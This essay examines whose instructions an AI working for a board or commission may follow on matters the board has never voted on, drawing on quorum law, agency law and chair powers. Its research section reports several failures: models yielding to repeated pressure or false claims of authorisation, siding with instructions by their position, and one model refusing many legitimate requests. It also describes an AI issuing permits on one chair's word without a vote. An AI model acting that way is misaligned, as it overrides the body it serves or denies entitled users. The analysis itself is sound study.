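# Acting for a board or commission on matters it has never voted on

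## What is the problem when a board has never voted on a matter?

Many organisations give their highest powers to a group, such as a city council, a school board, a company board or a regulatory commission like the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Such a group is called a collegial body. Its members have equal votes, and it acts only by voting. Between votes it still has members, staff and files, but its only decisions are those it has already made.

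Work arrives between a board's votes, and some of it raises an unvoted matter, which is a question within the board's power that none of its votes, rules or precedents settles. Clerks, managers and lawyers have always had to deal with such matters. An AI that works for a board will too, and it needs a way to decide whose instructions to follow. Few authors have addressed that question directly. Most of the relevant research comes from administrative law, agency law and the study of voting, and applying it to AI takes some inference.

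### How a collegial body acts

The Port of Seattle is a public agency that runs a harbour and an airport. Its *Commission Bylaws and Rules of Procedure* (2026) set out how its five elected commissioners make decisions. A quorum, the minimum attendance for doing business, is a majority of the commissioners in office. A motion passes only with yes votes from a majority of the membership, which is three votes on a full commission. Any commissioner may ask for a roll call, in which the clerk calls each name and records the answer. Once the commission approves a meeting's minutes, they replace what commissioners said there as the record of what the commission decided. If all five commissioners agree in discussion but nobody makes a motion, the commission has not made a decision.

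One member's agreement counts for even less. Under the Michigan State University Board of Trustees' *Article 13*, the trustees can bind the university only by acting together, and no trustee may commit the board without its prior approval. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 132U-104-020*, a regulation for another board of trustees, also bars a member from acting for the board unless the board has specifically instructed that member to do so. Even then, the member's power comes from a vote. If one commissioner could bind a port alone, the other four votes would not matter. Open-meeting requirements are a second reason for the rule in public bodies. The Washington Public Ports Association's *Delegation of Authority* (2026) explains that state law requires port commissioners to deliberate and act in the open, so they can use their powers only at a public meeting.

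In *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the usual American answer to how few members can act for a whole body. All five FTC commissioners had heard argument in a case against a company on two charges under price discrimination law. Two of them then retired, and a newly appointed commissioner, who had missed the argument, declined to take part. The remaining three agreed on one charge and split two to one on the other. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the part of the order that rested on the split vote, writing that "Two of five is too few."

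The Supreme Court reversed, holding that, unless a statute provides otherwise, a majority of a quorum may act for the body when the quorum is a simple majority of its members. The smallest quorum is the first whole number above half the membership, and if nobody else attends, the smallest winning vote is the first whole number above half the quorum. A five-member body can therefore act on two votes with a quorum of three, and a nine-member body on three votes with a quorum of five. The appeals court had found it hard to believe that Congress would let two members act for a politically balanced commission of five. The justices answered that almost all federal regulatory commissions have that structure and that Congress had given them varied voting rules, including a unanimity rule for the Federal Maritime Commission.

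*Flotill* therefore supplies a default, and some bodies set stricter or looser rules. Seattle's rule is stricter, requiring all three commissioners to vote yes at a meeting of three. The Federal Trade Commission's *Quorums* (2005) loosened the FTC's rule by redefining a quorum as a majority of the commissioners who are in office and not recused (standing aside because of a conflict of interest or a similar reason). With five in office and two recused, the quorum drops from three to two. A person or machine counting a body's votes has to know which rule that body uses.

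In a footnote to its notice, the FTC wrote that a quorum rule guards against wholly unrepresentative action by a handful of people. It does not guarantee that those present will reach the result the full membership would have reached, since only compulsory attendance could do that. Quorum law therefore allows a decision that the absent members might have outvoted, as long as enough members took part. The agency added that its rule leaves members who oppose an action the chance to change their colleagues' minds.

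### Principal, agent and actual authority

The legal terms for acting on another's behalf fit this problem fairly well. A principal is the person or body that an agent, human or AI, acts for. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a widely used summary of American agency law, the relationship begins when the principal shows that it agrees to have the agent act for it and under its control, and the agent also agrees.

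An agent acts for a principal and has a duty to stay within the authority the principal has given and to follow the principal's lawful instructions.

Actual authority is the power to act for a principal that comes from the principal's own words or conduct. When acting, the agent must reasonably believe that the principal wishes the act. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), a teaching text, splits this test into whether the belief is reasonable and whether it rests on what the principal said or did. The second part is difficult for a collegial body, because nothing its members say separately counts as the body's own words.

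An AI is an agent in this sense only by analogy. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, and software is not legally a person. The legal agent is more likely to be the employee or office that runs the software. The analogy is still useful because a court would ask that employee what the board did that led them to think they could act, and this is a good question to design the software to answer.

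### A crewless ship, due in four days

Suppose a five-member port commission, with rules much like Seattle's, uses an AI to process berth permits, which let a ship tie up at a given place for given dates. The AI checks the ship's dimensions, its insurance and the berth calendar, and issues the permit if everything is in order. It has done this thousands of times.

On a Monday it receives the port's first request involving a crewless cargo ship, which operators steer from a control room on shore. The ship is due on Friday, but the commission next meets in three weeks. The application form has a space for the name of the master on board, but the ship has none. The commission has never discussed who should handle such a ship's mooring lines, or who should respond if it catches fire beside a fuel barge.

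Whether the AI issues the permit or refuses it, the port will have taken a position on crewless shipping without a vote. Refusing also forces the owner to divert the ship. Holding the request until the meeting amounts to refusing it, because the ship will have come and gone. The timing is realistic, since Seattle's calendar for late 2026 leaves exactly three weeks between the regular meetings of November 17 and December 8.

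### Four kinds of silence

"The board has never voted on this" can describe quite different situations, and an AI that treats them all alike will make mistakes in some of them.

The matter may never have come up. The crewless ship is the clearest example. The minutes contain no debate, failed motion or passing remark about crewless ships, so anyone judging the commissioners' views has to rely on their votes on other matters.

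A general policy may cover the matter without mentioning it. The Port of Seattle's *Delegation of Responsibility and Authority to the Executive Director* (2023) allows the port's top manager to sign berthing agreements of up to five years without going to the commission. The agreement must use the standard form or one that the port's lawyers have approved, conform to the port's real estate policies, and not commit the port to a fixed payment above $1 million. A short stay by a crewless ship could meet all these conditions. But the same document reserves to the commission all authority it has not delegated, and gives it a part in authorising "new enterprises and initiatives". The ship's stay could be read as a short berthing agreement or as the start of a new enterprise, and the commission has not decided which reading applies.

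A board may also have discussed a matter without deciding it. In June 2023 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the six-member regulator of US campaign finance, considered a petition for rules on AI-generated content in campaign advertisements. A proposal to publish a notice asking for public comment did not get the four votes it needed (FEC, 2023). The vote split 3–3, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023), so the commission took no action. Seven weeks later it voted 6–0 to move a second petition from the same group forward, according to Roll Call's *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward* (2023). A deadlock is evidence only of what the members thought of one proposal on one day. Software that had stored the June tie as the commission's position would have been wrong by August, though the August vote only advanced a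 petition and did not adopt a rule.

Finally, the body may be unable to vote at all. Four of the FEC's seats, for example, fell vacant during 2025, one of them in a disputed removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* (2025). That left two commissioners, but the law requires four for meetings, advisory opinions and enforcement decisions. On December 7, 2026, hours before an expected Senate vote on two new members, Greenwood counted 19 months without a quorum and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties (*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026).

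New questions kept coming during those months. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote in July to urge the FEC and three other agencies to protect the midterm elections from AI-related risks. The same month, the FEC's *Week of July 20* (2026) listed a request from a county party committee in California asking whether it could accept certain funds from the county's elections office. The staff could publish the request and collect comments on it, but neither they nor the two remaining commissioners could answer it for the commission, even if both commissioners agreed. Staff continued routine work, such as processing campaign finance reports and flagging excessive contributions.

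Under the Restatement of Agency, when a principal that is not an individual loses the capacity to do an act, its agent's actual authority to do that act ends. Whether losing a quorum counts as losing capacity depends on the law governing the body. An AI working for a body that has lost its quorum may therefore have less authority than before, even if nobody has changed its instructions.

### What an AI changes

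A human permit clerk would find the crewless ship odd, set the form aside and ask someone. That pause is an informal safeguard, and it exists partly because clerks are slow. An AI can issue the permit seconds after the request arrives, before anyone at the port knows the request raised a question.

The software also handles many cases. If it treats a missing master as no obstacle for one ship, it will presumably do the same for later ships. By the time the commissioners meet, there may be a dozen permits, and several shipping lines may have made plans that depend on them. The commissioners can still vote, but a vote against the permits would now disrupt those plans.

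A language model can read twenty years of a board's minutes, which few clerks have done, and use them to estimate how each commissioner would vote. Some products already take in this kind of material. In 2026 Diligent, a company that sells software to boards, launched AI Board Member, an assistant for directors. *Agentic AI in the boardroom* (Schindlinger, 2026), on the company's website, describes a system that takes in board papers, committee minutes, policies and past decisions, adds public filings and news, and then answers directors' questions and helps them test strategies. Schindlinger writes that judgment still belongs to humans, and the product as described advises directors and does not act in the board's place. But a system would need the same minutes and past decisions to predict the board's next vote.

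### The five courses open to the AI

*47 USC 155* is an example of what legislators usually provide for a regulator. It organises the U.S. Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. It makes the chair the chief executive officer, has the commission organise its staff into bureaus, and lets the commission delegate most of its functions by majority vote. It also requires the commission to meet at least once a month. It doesn't address acting on a vote that the commissioners would probably cast but haven't. If acting on a probable vote is included, the port's AI has five options.

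- It can follow the chair. The chair is easy to reach and often runs the body's daily business, but has one vote of five.
- It can follow the staff, for instance the harbour master or the port's lawyer. They know the most about ships and permits, and they have no vote.
- It can rely on a standing delegation, a general grant, voted by the body or set by law, that lets a member, committee or employee decide a class of matters. Seattle's rule on berthing agreements is one. Some delegations contain a novelty rule, which sends new questions of law, fact or policy back to the full body.
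- It can act on a majority forecast, a prediction of how the body would vote if asked. How accurate such forecasts are is a separate matter.
- It can ask the members and wait for their answer.

Boards already sometimes rely on forecasts of agreement. In Seattle, the commission's president places routine items on a "consent agenda", a bundle that passes in a single vote without debate, when the president believes that all the commissioners agree. Any commissioner present can still pull an item out of the bundle, and the commission votes on the rest. An AI that issued the permit based on its own forecast would give the commissioners no chance to object or vote.

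Asking the commission is also more feasible than the three-week gap suggests. Seattle's commission president can call a special meeting on 24 hours' notice, so a port with the same rule could put the crewless ship to a vote before Friday. But someone would have to decide that one ship was worth assembling the commission for, and the AI cannot call the meeting itself.

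## What may the chair decide alone?

Chairs tend to have broad legal power over how a body does its work but little over what it decides. The chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is typical. Under the U.S. Code, the chair presides at meetings, represents the commission before Congress and other agencies, and organises its work so that it moves promptly. Any commissioner may still send Congress their own views or a minority's. The chair appoints the managing director, but the commission must approve the choice. None of these powers lets the chair grant a licence or adopt a rule alone.

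### Administration and policy

Administration and policy are hard to separate in practice, and the US Chemical Safety Board, a five-seat board that investigates chemical accidents, had a long dispute over the difference. By law its chair is "Chief Executive Officer" and exercises its "executive and administrative functions", but Congress did not define these terms. In 1999 the chair claimed complete authority over everything except investigation reports, certain safety recommendations and regulations. The other members replied that the chair ran daily administration under the board's policies, but they accepted that the chair had substantial discretion to act alone on issues where the board had no policy.

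Both sides agreed to be bound by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for federal agencies. Its opinion, *Division of Powers and Responsibilities* (2000), mostly favoured the members. The chair does the daily work of carrying out the board's decisions, but cannot make those decisions without some form of board approval. The office reasoned from company law, where a chief executive ranks below the board and gets most of their powers from board resolutions, bylaws and custom. The chair keeps some managerial freedom, though, that the board cannot take over. If the two disagree about whether a matter is the chair's to decide, the board's view prevails unless it is arbitrary or unreasonable.

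Under the opinion, a board can give approval by expressly delegating authority or by acquiescing, which means letting the chair do something without objecting. The department observed that the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board had gained much influence this way over the years. Acquiescence is a poor guide to a matter the board has never voted on, though. Port commissioners who have watched their chair approve routine berth permits for a decade have arguably accepted that practice, but they have had no occasion to accept or reject the chair's handling of a crewless ship.

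The members' concession of 1999 would have helped a chair who faced a new question, but the Chemical Safety Board's current rules require a vote on any business they don't expressly assign to the chair. Under *Board Order 028* (2026), the chair can assign work to staff and spend up to $50,000, but needs a majority to appoint the head of a major office or change the agency's structure. A majority also settles any disagreement among members about what the order means.

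The order also covers the chair's public statements. All members, including the chair, must present views as their own unless the board has already voted to adopt them. An AI reading a chair's speeches and emails could sensibly apply the same rule.

If the chair is the only member left, the order raises the spending limit to $350,000 per item and lets the chair approve investigation reports. The chair cannot abolish an office or amend the board's orders, including this one, so even these wider powers come from votes that a fuller board took earlier.

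### How a chair can block a majority

A chair who cannot make policy alone may still be able to block it. *Commission Chairs* (Todd Phillips, 2023) describes a fight at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in December 2021, when three Democratic directors wanted to publish a request for information about bank mergers. The Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, had only one vote, but she set the agenda and the staff reported to her, and the agency's general counsel refused to let the request go out. McWilliams announced her resignation at the end of the month.

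The following July, after she had left, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of a Majority of the FDIC Board to Present Items* (2022) concluded that a chair may set the agenda but may not stop a majority from bringing an item to a vote. The statute puts the board in charge of managing the agency. The bylaws do not mention any power to block items, and they let any two directors request a special meeting and let the board vote in writing. The office found no earlier dispute of this kind at the FDIC.

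The office did not address whether fewer than a majority could force an item onto the agenda. It assumed, without deciding, that a board might be able to give its chair a blocking power, at least if the board could revoke it. Phillips objects that the opinion suggested no way to override a chair who refuses to allow a vote. Delay is also a problem, because a majority that takes seven months to win its argument will be too late for any matter that had to be settled in three weeks.

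Phillips read the statutes of 82 federal commissions that existed in 2021 to find out how common powerful chairs are, leaving out agencies with a single head and those with no Senate-confirmed leaders. Regulatory commissions write binding rules for private parties, adjudicatory ones only decide cases that other agencies bring, and executive ones mostly provide services. Phillips counted a chair as strong if the statute makes the chair the commission's chief executive, lets the chair appoint its executive director, or does not assign executive authority to anyone.

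| Type of commission | Number | Chair is chief executive | Chair appoints executive director | Statute silent | Counted as strong-chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 23 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| Adjudicatory | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Executive | 51 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 82 | 32 | 5 | 12 | 49 |

By this count 60% of the commissions have strong chairs, including every regulator except the FEC and the National Labor Relations Board.

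The column of silent statutes is the weak point, because Phillips knew from personal experience that several of those chairs direct their agencies and inferred that the rest do too. That may well be right, but without the twelve silent statutes, the total for strong chairs drops to 37 of 82, or 45%, and the figure for regulators to 15 of 23. Strong chairs would still be usual among regulators, but no longer among federal commissions as a whole.

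The table measures control of staff, but in this field the strong-chair model also includes control of the agenda, which Phillips coded separately. Members other than the chair have some statutory power over the agenda at only 14 of the 82 commissions, and that power is usually narrow. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, one member can force a review of a staff action taken under delegated authority but cannot force a vote on a new proposal. The FEC is the only commission where any single member can bring up any matter. These figures leave out bylaws, and the FDIC is not among the 14 even though its bylaws let two directors request a meeting. Finding out a particular chair's powers therefore requires reading that body's own rules.

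Agenda power matters more because the other members lack the staff to write their own proposals. They typically have one to five personal staff, if any, and a major federal rule can need hundreds of pages of supporting text. So the chair has the agency's staff draft the rule, and the others negotiate over the wording. SEC members by tradition see the draft thirty days before the vote. Members of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, see it seven days before.

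Some decisions never reach the members. The FCC's enforcement staff could settle matters of up to $100,000 without the commissioners. According to a congressional report that Phillips cites, staff recommended a $1.3 million fine against T-Mobile in 2005, and the chair cut it to $100,000 so that the company could avoid review by the full commission.

Phillips also cites a count of FCC votes by Eric Hunnicutt and Adam Candeub, in which chairs dissented or wrote separately, in whole or in part, on 119 of 9,279 orders, about 1.3%. The count covers only orders that came to a vote, and chairs who choose which orders do will rarely lose, whatever their colleagues think about the rest. The low rate therefore doesn't prove that the chair nearly always knows what the majority wants.

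### Are the other members getting weaker?

Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, argue that commissioners other than chairs are leaving sooner. They collected the dates of service of 684 former members of eleven US commissions, going back to 1914. Members other than chairs who were appointed in the 1980s stayed 6.0 years on average. The average fell to 5.1 years for those appointed in the 1990s, 4.8 in the 2000s and 3.9 in the 2010s. Chairs' terms went up and down without a similar decline.

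Feinstein and Zaring suspect that members leave sooner because the job has lost power. Reorganisation plans in the 1950s and 1960s gave chairs control of administration. Commissions then moved from deciding cases, where every member hears the argument, to writing rules, where staff do most of the work. Commissions also recorded 600 transfers of authority to others between 1980 and 2016, 365 of them to civil servants, whom the chair usually supervises. Even the open-meetings law may have helped chairs, because a discussion among several commissioners can count as a "meeting" but a private talk between a chair and staff does not.

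The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Feinstein and Zaring describe polarisation and pressure from the White House growing over the same decades, and either could make people leave. The year of appointment also explains only about 2% of the variation in how long these members served. The decline still matters here, because members who leave after four years have cast fewer votes from which to work out their views.

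The Supreme Court probably strengthened federal chairs further on June 29, 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely fire members of dozens of commissions at will. Governors of the Federal Reserve kept their protection in a separate ruling that day. The president selects the chair, or strongly influences the choice, at 55 of the 82 commissions that Phillips studied. A member who opposes that chair may now risk being fired. The chair still has only one vote, however, and a proposal still needs a majority.

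### One member acting for all

A body can sometimes vote to let one member decide. Under the U.S. Code, the FCC may delegate to an individual commissioner, who could be the chair. That commissioner's decision has the same force as one by the full commission, though the commission may review it.

English local government has had a stricter rule. In *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, ex parte Hillingdon London Borough Council* (1986), the chairman of a council's planning committee had authorised enforcement notices. The Local Government Act 1972 let councils act through a committee, a sub-committee or an officer, but did not mention individual councillors. The council argued in effect that its chairman could count as a committee of one. The court held that a committee needs more than one member, so the chairman had no power to authorise the notices. Parliament has since let individual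 members of a council's cabinet take some decisions, but that power also comes from statute and not from the office of chair.

Councils often worked around the rule by delegating a decision to an officer, who had to consult the chair first. The officer still had to decide independently. In *R v Port Talbot Borough Council, ex parte Jones* (1988), a court quashed a housing decision because the officer had given way to the chair. By analogy, an AI with delegated authority could ask the chair for advice, but it should not treat the reply as an order, because the body did not delegate the decision to the chair.

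Many British universities, health bodies and schools allow "chair's action", in which the chair decides something urgent that would normally go to the members. Under the School Governance (Roles, Procedures and Allowances) (England) Regulations 2013, a school's chair of governors may act alone if, in the chair's opinion, waiting until the earliest date on which the governors could reasonably meet would be seriously detrimental to the school, a pupil, a parent or a member of staff. The chair cannot use this power for functions that the governors are barred from delegating. Bodies that allow chair's action commonly require a report to the next meeting, and some ask the members to approve the decision afterwards.

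The Chemical Safety Board has a related arrangement for accidents, where evidence can disappear within hours. Its chair may open an investigation and send investigators in consultation with the other members, who can vote to cancel the investigation and recall the investigators. This safeguard would work less well for a decision that is harder to reverse, such as letting a ship unload.

The crewless ship request in the port example would probably fail the schools' test. The members could reasonably hold a special meeting before the ship arrives, even if their next regular meeting would be too late. The harm from delay would also fall mainly on the shipowner, while the English rule covers harm to the school and its people. An AI applying such a rule would have to check how soon the members could meet, as well as when their next regular meeting is scheduled.

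### Interest rates between meetings

The Federal Reserve is a much larger example of one person acting between votes. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets the target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. It meets about eight times a year, and for years its chairs often changed the rate between meetings.

From July 1990 to September 1992, under Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's target for the federal funds rate fell from 8.25% to 3%, and most of the cuts came between meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee. On April 18, 1994, Greenspan raised the target from 3.5% to 3.75% after a conference call with the committee's members, about halfway between the meetings of March 22 and May 17.

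These moves relied on the directive, the instruction that the committee approved at each meeting and sent to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which traded on its behalf. From 1983 to 1999 the directive included a sentence about possible changes before the next meeting. A symmetric directive treated tightening and easing alike, while an asymmetric one favored one of them, often through a single word. For example, slightly tighter conditions "would" be acceptable, while slightly easier ones "might" be.

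Daniel Thornton and David Wheelock traced this practice in *A History of the Asymmetric Policy Directive* (2000). They considered several explanations for the lean, including that it gave the chair more room to move in one direction and that it helped members who disagreed with one another vote for the same text. If members accepted "would" as a compromise, the word may reflect how they reached agreement rather than how much freedom they meant to give the chair.

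The chairs were mostly using delegated power, not guessing what the majority wanted. The committee had voted on a text that allowed for changes before the next meeting, limited their size with words like "slightly", and expired when the members met again. The chair's role in ordering the changes rested in good part on long practice, which is close to what the Justice Department calls acquiescence.

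The chair still had to guess what the members would accept when deciding whether a quarter-point rise was "acceptable", and could expect trouble at the next meeting if the guess was wrong. But the guess helped the chair decide how to use a power that the committee had already granted. If the committee had voted to leave rates unchanged until its next meeting, correctly guessing that seven of the twelve members now favoured a rise would not have given the chair the same authority. The port's AI has no comparable directive for crewless ships.

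### When the votes are tied

In many assemblies the person presiding has a casting vote, which breaks a tie. The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons votes only to break a tie, and follows principles associated with John Evelyn Denison, Speaker from 1857 to 1872. Where possible, the Speaker votes to let discussion continue. Otherwise, the Speaker votes so that the House takes no decision without a majority and an existing bill stays as it is.

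The rule is rarely needed but still used. On April 3, 2019, members split 310 to 310 on whether to set aside time for more votes on alternatives to the government's Brexit plan. The Speaker, John Bercow, voted no, reasoning that the chair should not create a majority that does not otherwise exist.

Denison's rule binds the Speaker by convention, and many boards do not follow it. The president of a port commission like Seattle's votes as an ordinary member, and a tied motion fails. The rule's reasoning still applies to an AI that is unsure how a board would vote. Suppose two commissioners have told staff that they would admit the crewless ship, two have said they would not, and the fifth cannot be reached. If the AI issues the permit because it thinks the fifth would probably agree, it has supplied the third vote itself. It should instead follow Denison's principle and keep the question open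 for the commissioners, and it should not issue the permit if they cannot decide before Friday.

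## What changes if an AI treats the chair's word as the body's?

Instead of counting commissioners, the port's AI could ask the commission's president and do what the president says. That rule would give a chair a power that even strong chairs do not have now. It is easy to build, though, and may look harmless because chairs already run much of their boards' daily business.

### From blocking to acting

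In the FDIC dispute of 2021, the chair could keep things as they were by blocking a majority's request, but she could not have adopted a merger policy of her own.

Suppose three of the five port commissioners would turn the crewless ship away, while the president and one colleague would admit it. To get the ship in, the president needs either a third vote or an employee willing to issue the permit without one. The permit clerk or the port's lawyer might ask when the commission voted, or mention the matter to another commissioner. But if an AI issues the permits and takes the president's word as the commission's, the president can get the permit just by sending the AI a message.

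The three commissioners who disagree then need a meeting, a place on the agenda and a motion to undo the decision. In the strong-chair model, the president controls the agenda and can now use it to protect a decision that never had a majority. If the bylaws let a majority force a vote, the three will eventually win, but the ship may have unloaded and left by then.

Employees are an imperfect check. At the FDIC the general counsel took the chair's side, and a clerk whose manager answers to the president has reasons to keep quiet. Software could do better, since it can look for a vote every time and has no job to lose. But a rule of obeying the chair removes the check a clerk provides by asking whether the body voted, and doesn't replace it with another.

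The effect could also build up. Each permit enters the port's records, and a later software search for the commission's practice might turn up a dozen crewless ships admitted, with no sign that one person approved them all. The Justice Department's opinion on the Chemical Safety Board counted acquiescence as a form of approval, so the president could argue that the commissioners had accepted the practice, although they could fairly reply that nobody had told them.

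Chairs already shape the record in other ways. *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’* (Shein, 2025) describes the work of researchers writing for *Harvard Business Review*, who interviewed 27 board chairs of companies listed on the Toronto Stock Exchange. The researchers found that chairs get influence from managing the agenda, summarising discussions and reviewing members' performance. They feared that AI would weaken chairs by taking over these tasks, and advised chairs to review and improve any summary that an AI writes. They may be right about software that only drafts papers. But if an AI later reads those summaries to work out what the board wants, a chair who edits them is also editing the AI's evidence, and could gain influence instead.

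### What models do when several people instruct them

Developers have mostly built language models to serve one person at a time. The usual chat format has a single "user" role, so messages from five commissioners would reach the model as labelled text inside that one role. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 26 models handle this.

In their first task, each simulated user has a job title and an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. A chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. Under the prompt, the model must satisfy everyone where it can and, in a conflict, follow the user with more authority. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it chose which instructions to accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9.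 Carrying out the chosen instructions was harder when users disagreed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

The best models can apply a ranking fairly reliably once someone supplies it. This can help or hurt a board, depending on whether the ranking is right. If the port's staff ranked the president above the other commissioners, a good model would usually put the president first, even though all five have equal votes.

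Yang and colleagues also checked whether job titles influence models that have been told to ignore them. They gave the highest authority to the most junior title and stated in the prompt that authority followed ownership of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 12.5), while the other three models' accuracy barely changed. The effect is modest and appeared in one older model, but it is a reason to check whether the word "president" still influences a model that has been told the president has one vote.

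In a second task, a list determined who could see restricted information, regardless of rank. Some simulated users pressured the model or falsely claimed authorisation. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting the information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a user who keeps asking may get further than one who asks once. GPT-5.6 Sol protected the information almost perfectly but scored only 60.4 for serving people who were entitled to it, and a port would soon stop using an AI that refused its president's proper requests that often.

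The last task, arranging a meeting, is closer to consulting a board. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Llama 3 70B, an older model, announced agreement on a time that one participant had just called impossible. When the researchers replaced the participants with a single organiser who answered from everyone's calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models tested. This gives designers a practical reason to route everything through the chair. However, a chair may have only an impression of how colleagues would vote, whereas the organiser had accurate calendars.

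*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks instructions instead of people. Its 853 tasks number the competing instructions, with up to 12 levels, and the one with the lower number takes priority. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that takes priority and, in the coding tasks, writes code that works. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. Accuracy on the coding tasks fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 points from a version with six levels and no conflicts to one with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. The models tested were from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

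Their rule for ties matters more for a board. If two instructions with the same number conflict, the model should follow the later one. Commissioners are equals, so a port that gave them all the same number would let whoever wrote last decide, even against four colleagues. The tasks never required this rule, because conflicting instructions always had different numbers.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, mainly studied what a model does when nobody tells it which source outranks which. They wrote 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources give incompatible instructions: an operator's policy, a configuration file, a user, the output of a software tool and a saved note. They ran 14 open-weight models and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

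The order of the instructions had a large effect. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first, depending on the model and its settings. When they were in separate messages, 23% to 63% did. An AI reading the port's email could therefore side with one commissioner because of where a message appeared. The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found a warning or a hedge in at most 2.9% of such replies. At the port, the permit might go out with no note that two commissioners had objected.

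One experiment resembles a vote. The sources split into two camps, such as three against two or four against one, and of the replies that followed either camp, between 66% and 75% followed the larger one. Picking one source at random would favour the larger camp 60% of the time in a three-to-two split and 80% in a four-to-one split, so these results give little sign that the models were counting. Nobody had told them to count, though, and they might do better with a voting rule in the prompt.

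### A principal that exists only through a vote

None of these three studies includes a principal that can act only by vote. In each, a single source can give a valid instruction, and the model has to work out which source prevails. A single port commissioner cannot give a valid instruction for the commission, and even matching emails from all five commissioners would not amount to a vote.

A better test for this purpose would give a model the bylaws, the minutes and a message from each commissioner. The researchers would vary whether a motion had passed and check whether the model acted only when one had. They could also have the chair insist that a vote was unnecessary. Yang and colleagues caution that the ranking in their tests is not a recommendation. They write that authority in real use should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on things like ownership, delegation and consent.

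The wider research has similar gaps. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person and came to involve several, and identified 118 risks. Some concerned authority, such as agents skipping a required approval or accepting superficial signs of identity as proof that someone was the owner. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118, or 27%.

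Responses to authority problems include permission records for each user, extra approval for important actions and logs of where each instruction came from. These could help the port, but only if the permission record shows that the president may call a meeting but may not decide policy alone. If the record lists the president as the system's owner, the same safeguards will make the AI obey the president more dependably.

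### What the developers' rules say

The companies that make AI models publish rules about whose instructions count. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines principals as those whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists three: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users.

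OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to reconcile instructions. Instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and each has an authority level, as OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Zhang and colleagues point out that the administrators, moderators and ordinary members of a group chat can all end up in the single "user" role.

Neither company's categories include a body that acts by vote. The port would probably count as an operator or developer, because its staff wrote the AI's standing instructions, and the president would count as a user. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, which protects the commission if the standing instructions require a vote to settle new policy. But under a strong chair, the people who write those instructions work for the chair, and if they write that the president speaks for the port, the ranking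 protects the president instead.

Anthropic's guidance on its own decisions is a useful model for boards. *Understanding Principals*, a web copy of a chapter on Claude's principals, attributes Anthropic's decisions to its "official processes for legitimate decision-making". By that reasoning, a message from one executive is not automatically a decision of Anthropic. A designer could extend the idea to customers, so that an AI counts only what the port commission decides under its voting rules as the commission's decision, whoever sends the message.

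OpenAI also expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world. A missing arrival time is such a detail. Whether the port accepts crewless ships is a policy question, even though the only sign of it on the permit form is a blank space for the master's name.

### The case for following the chair

There is still a reasonable case for following the chair. The president gives one clear answer, while five commissioners might give several or none. The answer can come within minutes, and if it turns out badly, the public knows whom to hold responsible. Chairs and majorities also seem to agree most of the time. In the count of FCC votes that Phillips cites, chairs dissented or wrote separately on about 1.3% of orders. If a president speaks for the majority 99 times in 100, holding a vote every time seems like a lot of work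 to catch the one exception.

But the overall rate of agreement can be high even when the rate is low on matters that divide a board. Suppose a port handles 1,000 requests a year. On 980 of them, every commissioner agrees with the president. The other 20 are contested, and the president is in the majority on 10. The president then agrees with the majority 99% of the time overall but only half the time on contested requests. The same gap can arise wherever contested matters are rare. Existing rules already cover most routine requests, so contested requests may well make up a larger share of the unvoted matters that reach the president. Some unvoted matters will still be uncontroversial, and the crewless ship might be one of them.

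Past agreement between the chair and the body also depends partly on the need for votes, which makes chairs drop or change proposals that cannot pass. If an AI acts on the chair's word alone because the two have usually agreed, it removes that need, and they could agree less often.

It helps to have a named person to hold responsible, but a log of who gave each instruction provides much of that benefit. Naming the president also doesn't settle whether the president had the power to decide. The shipowner and the port could still argue over whether the permit was valid.

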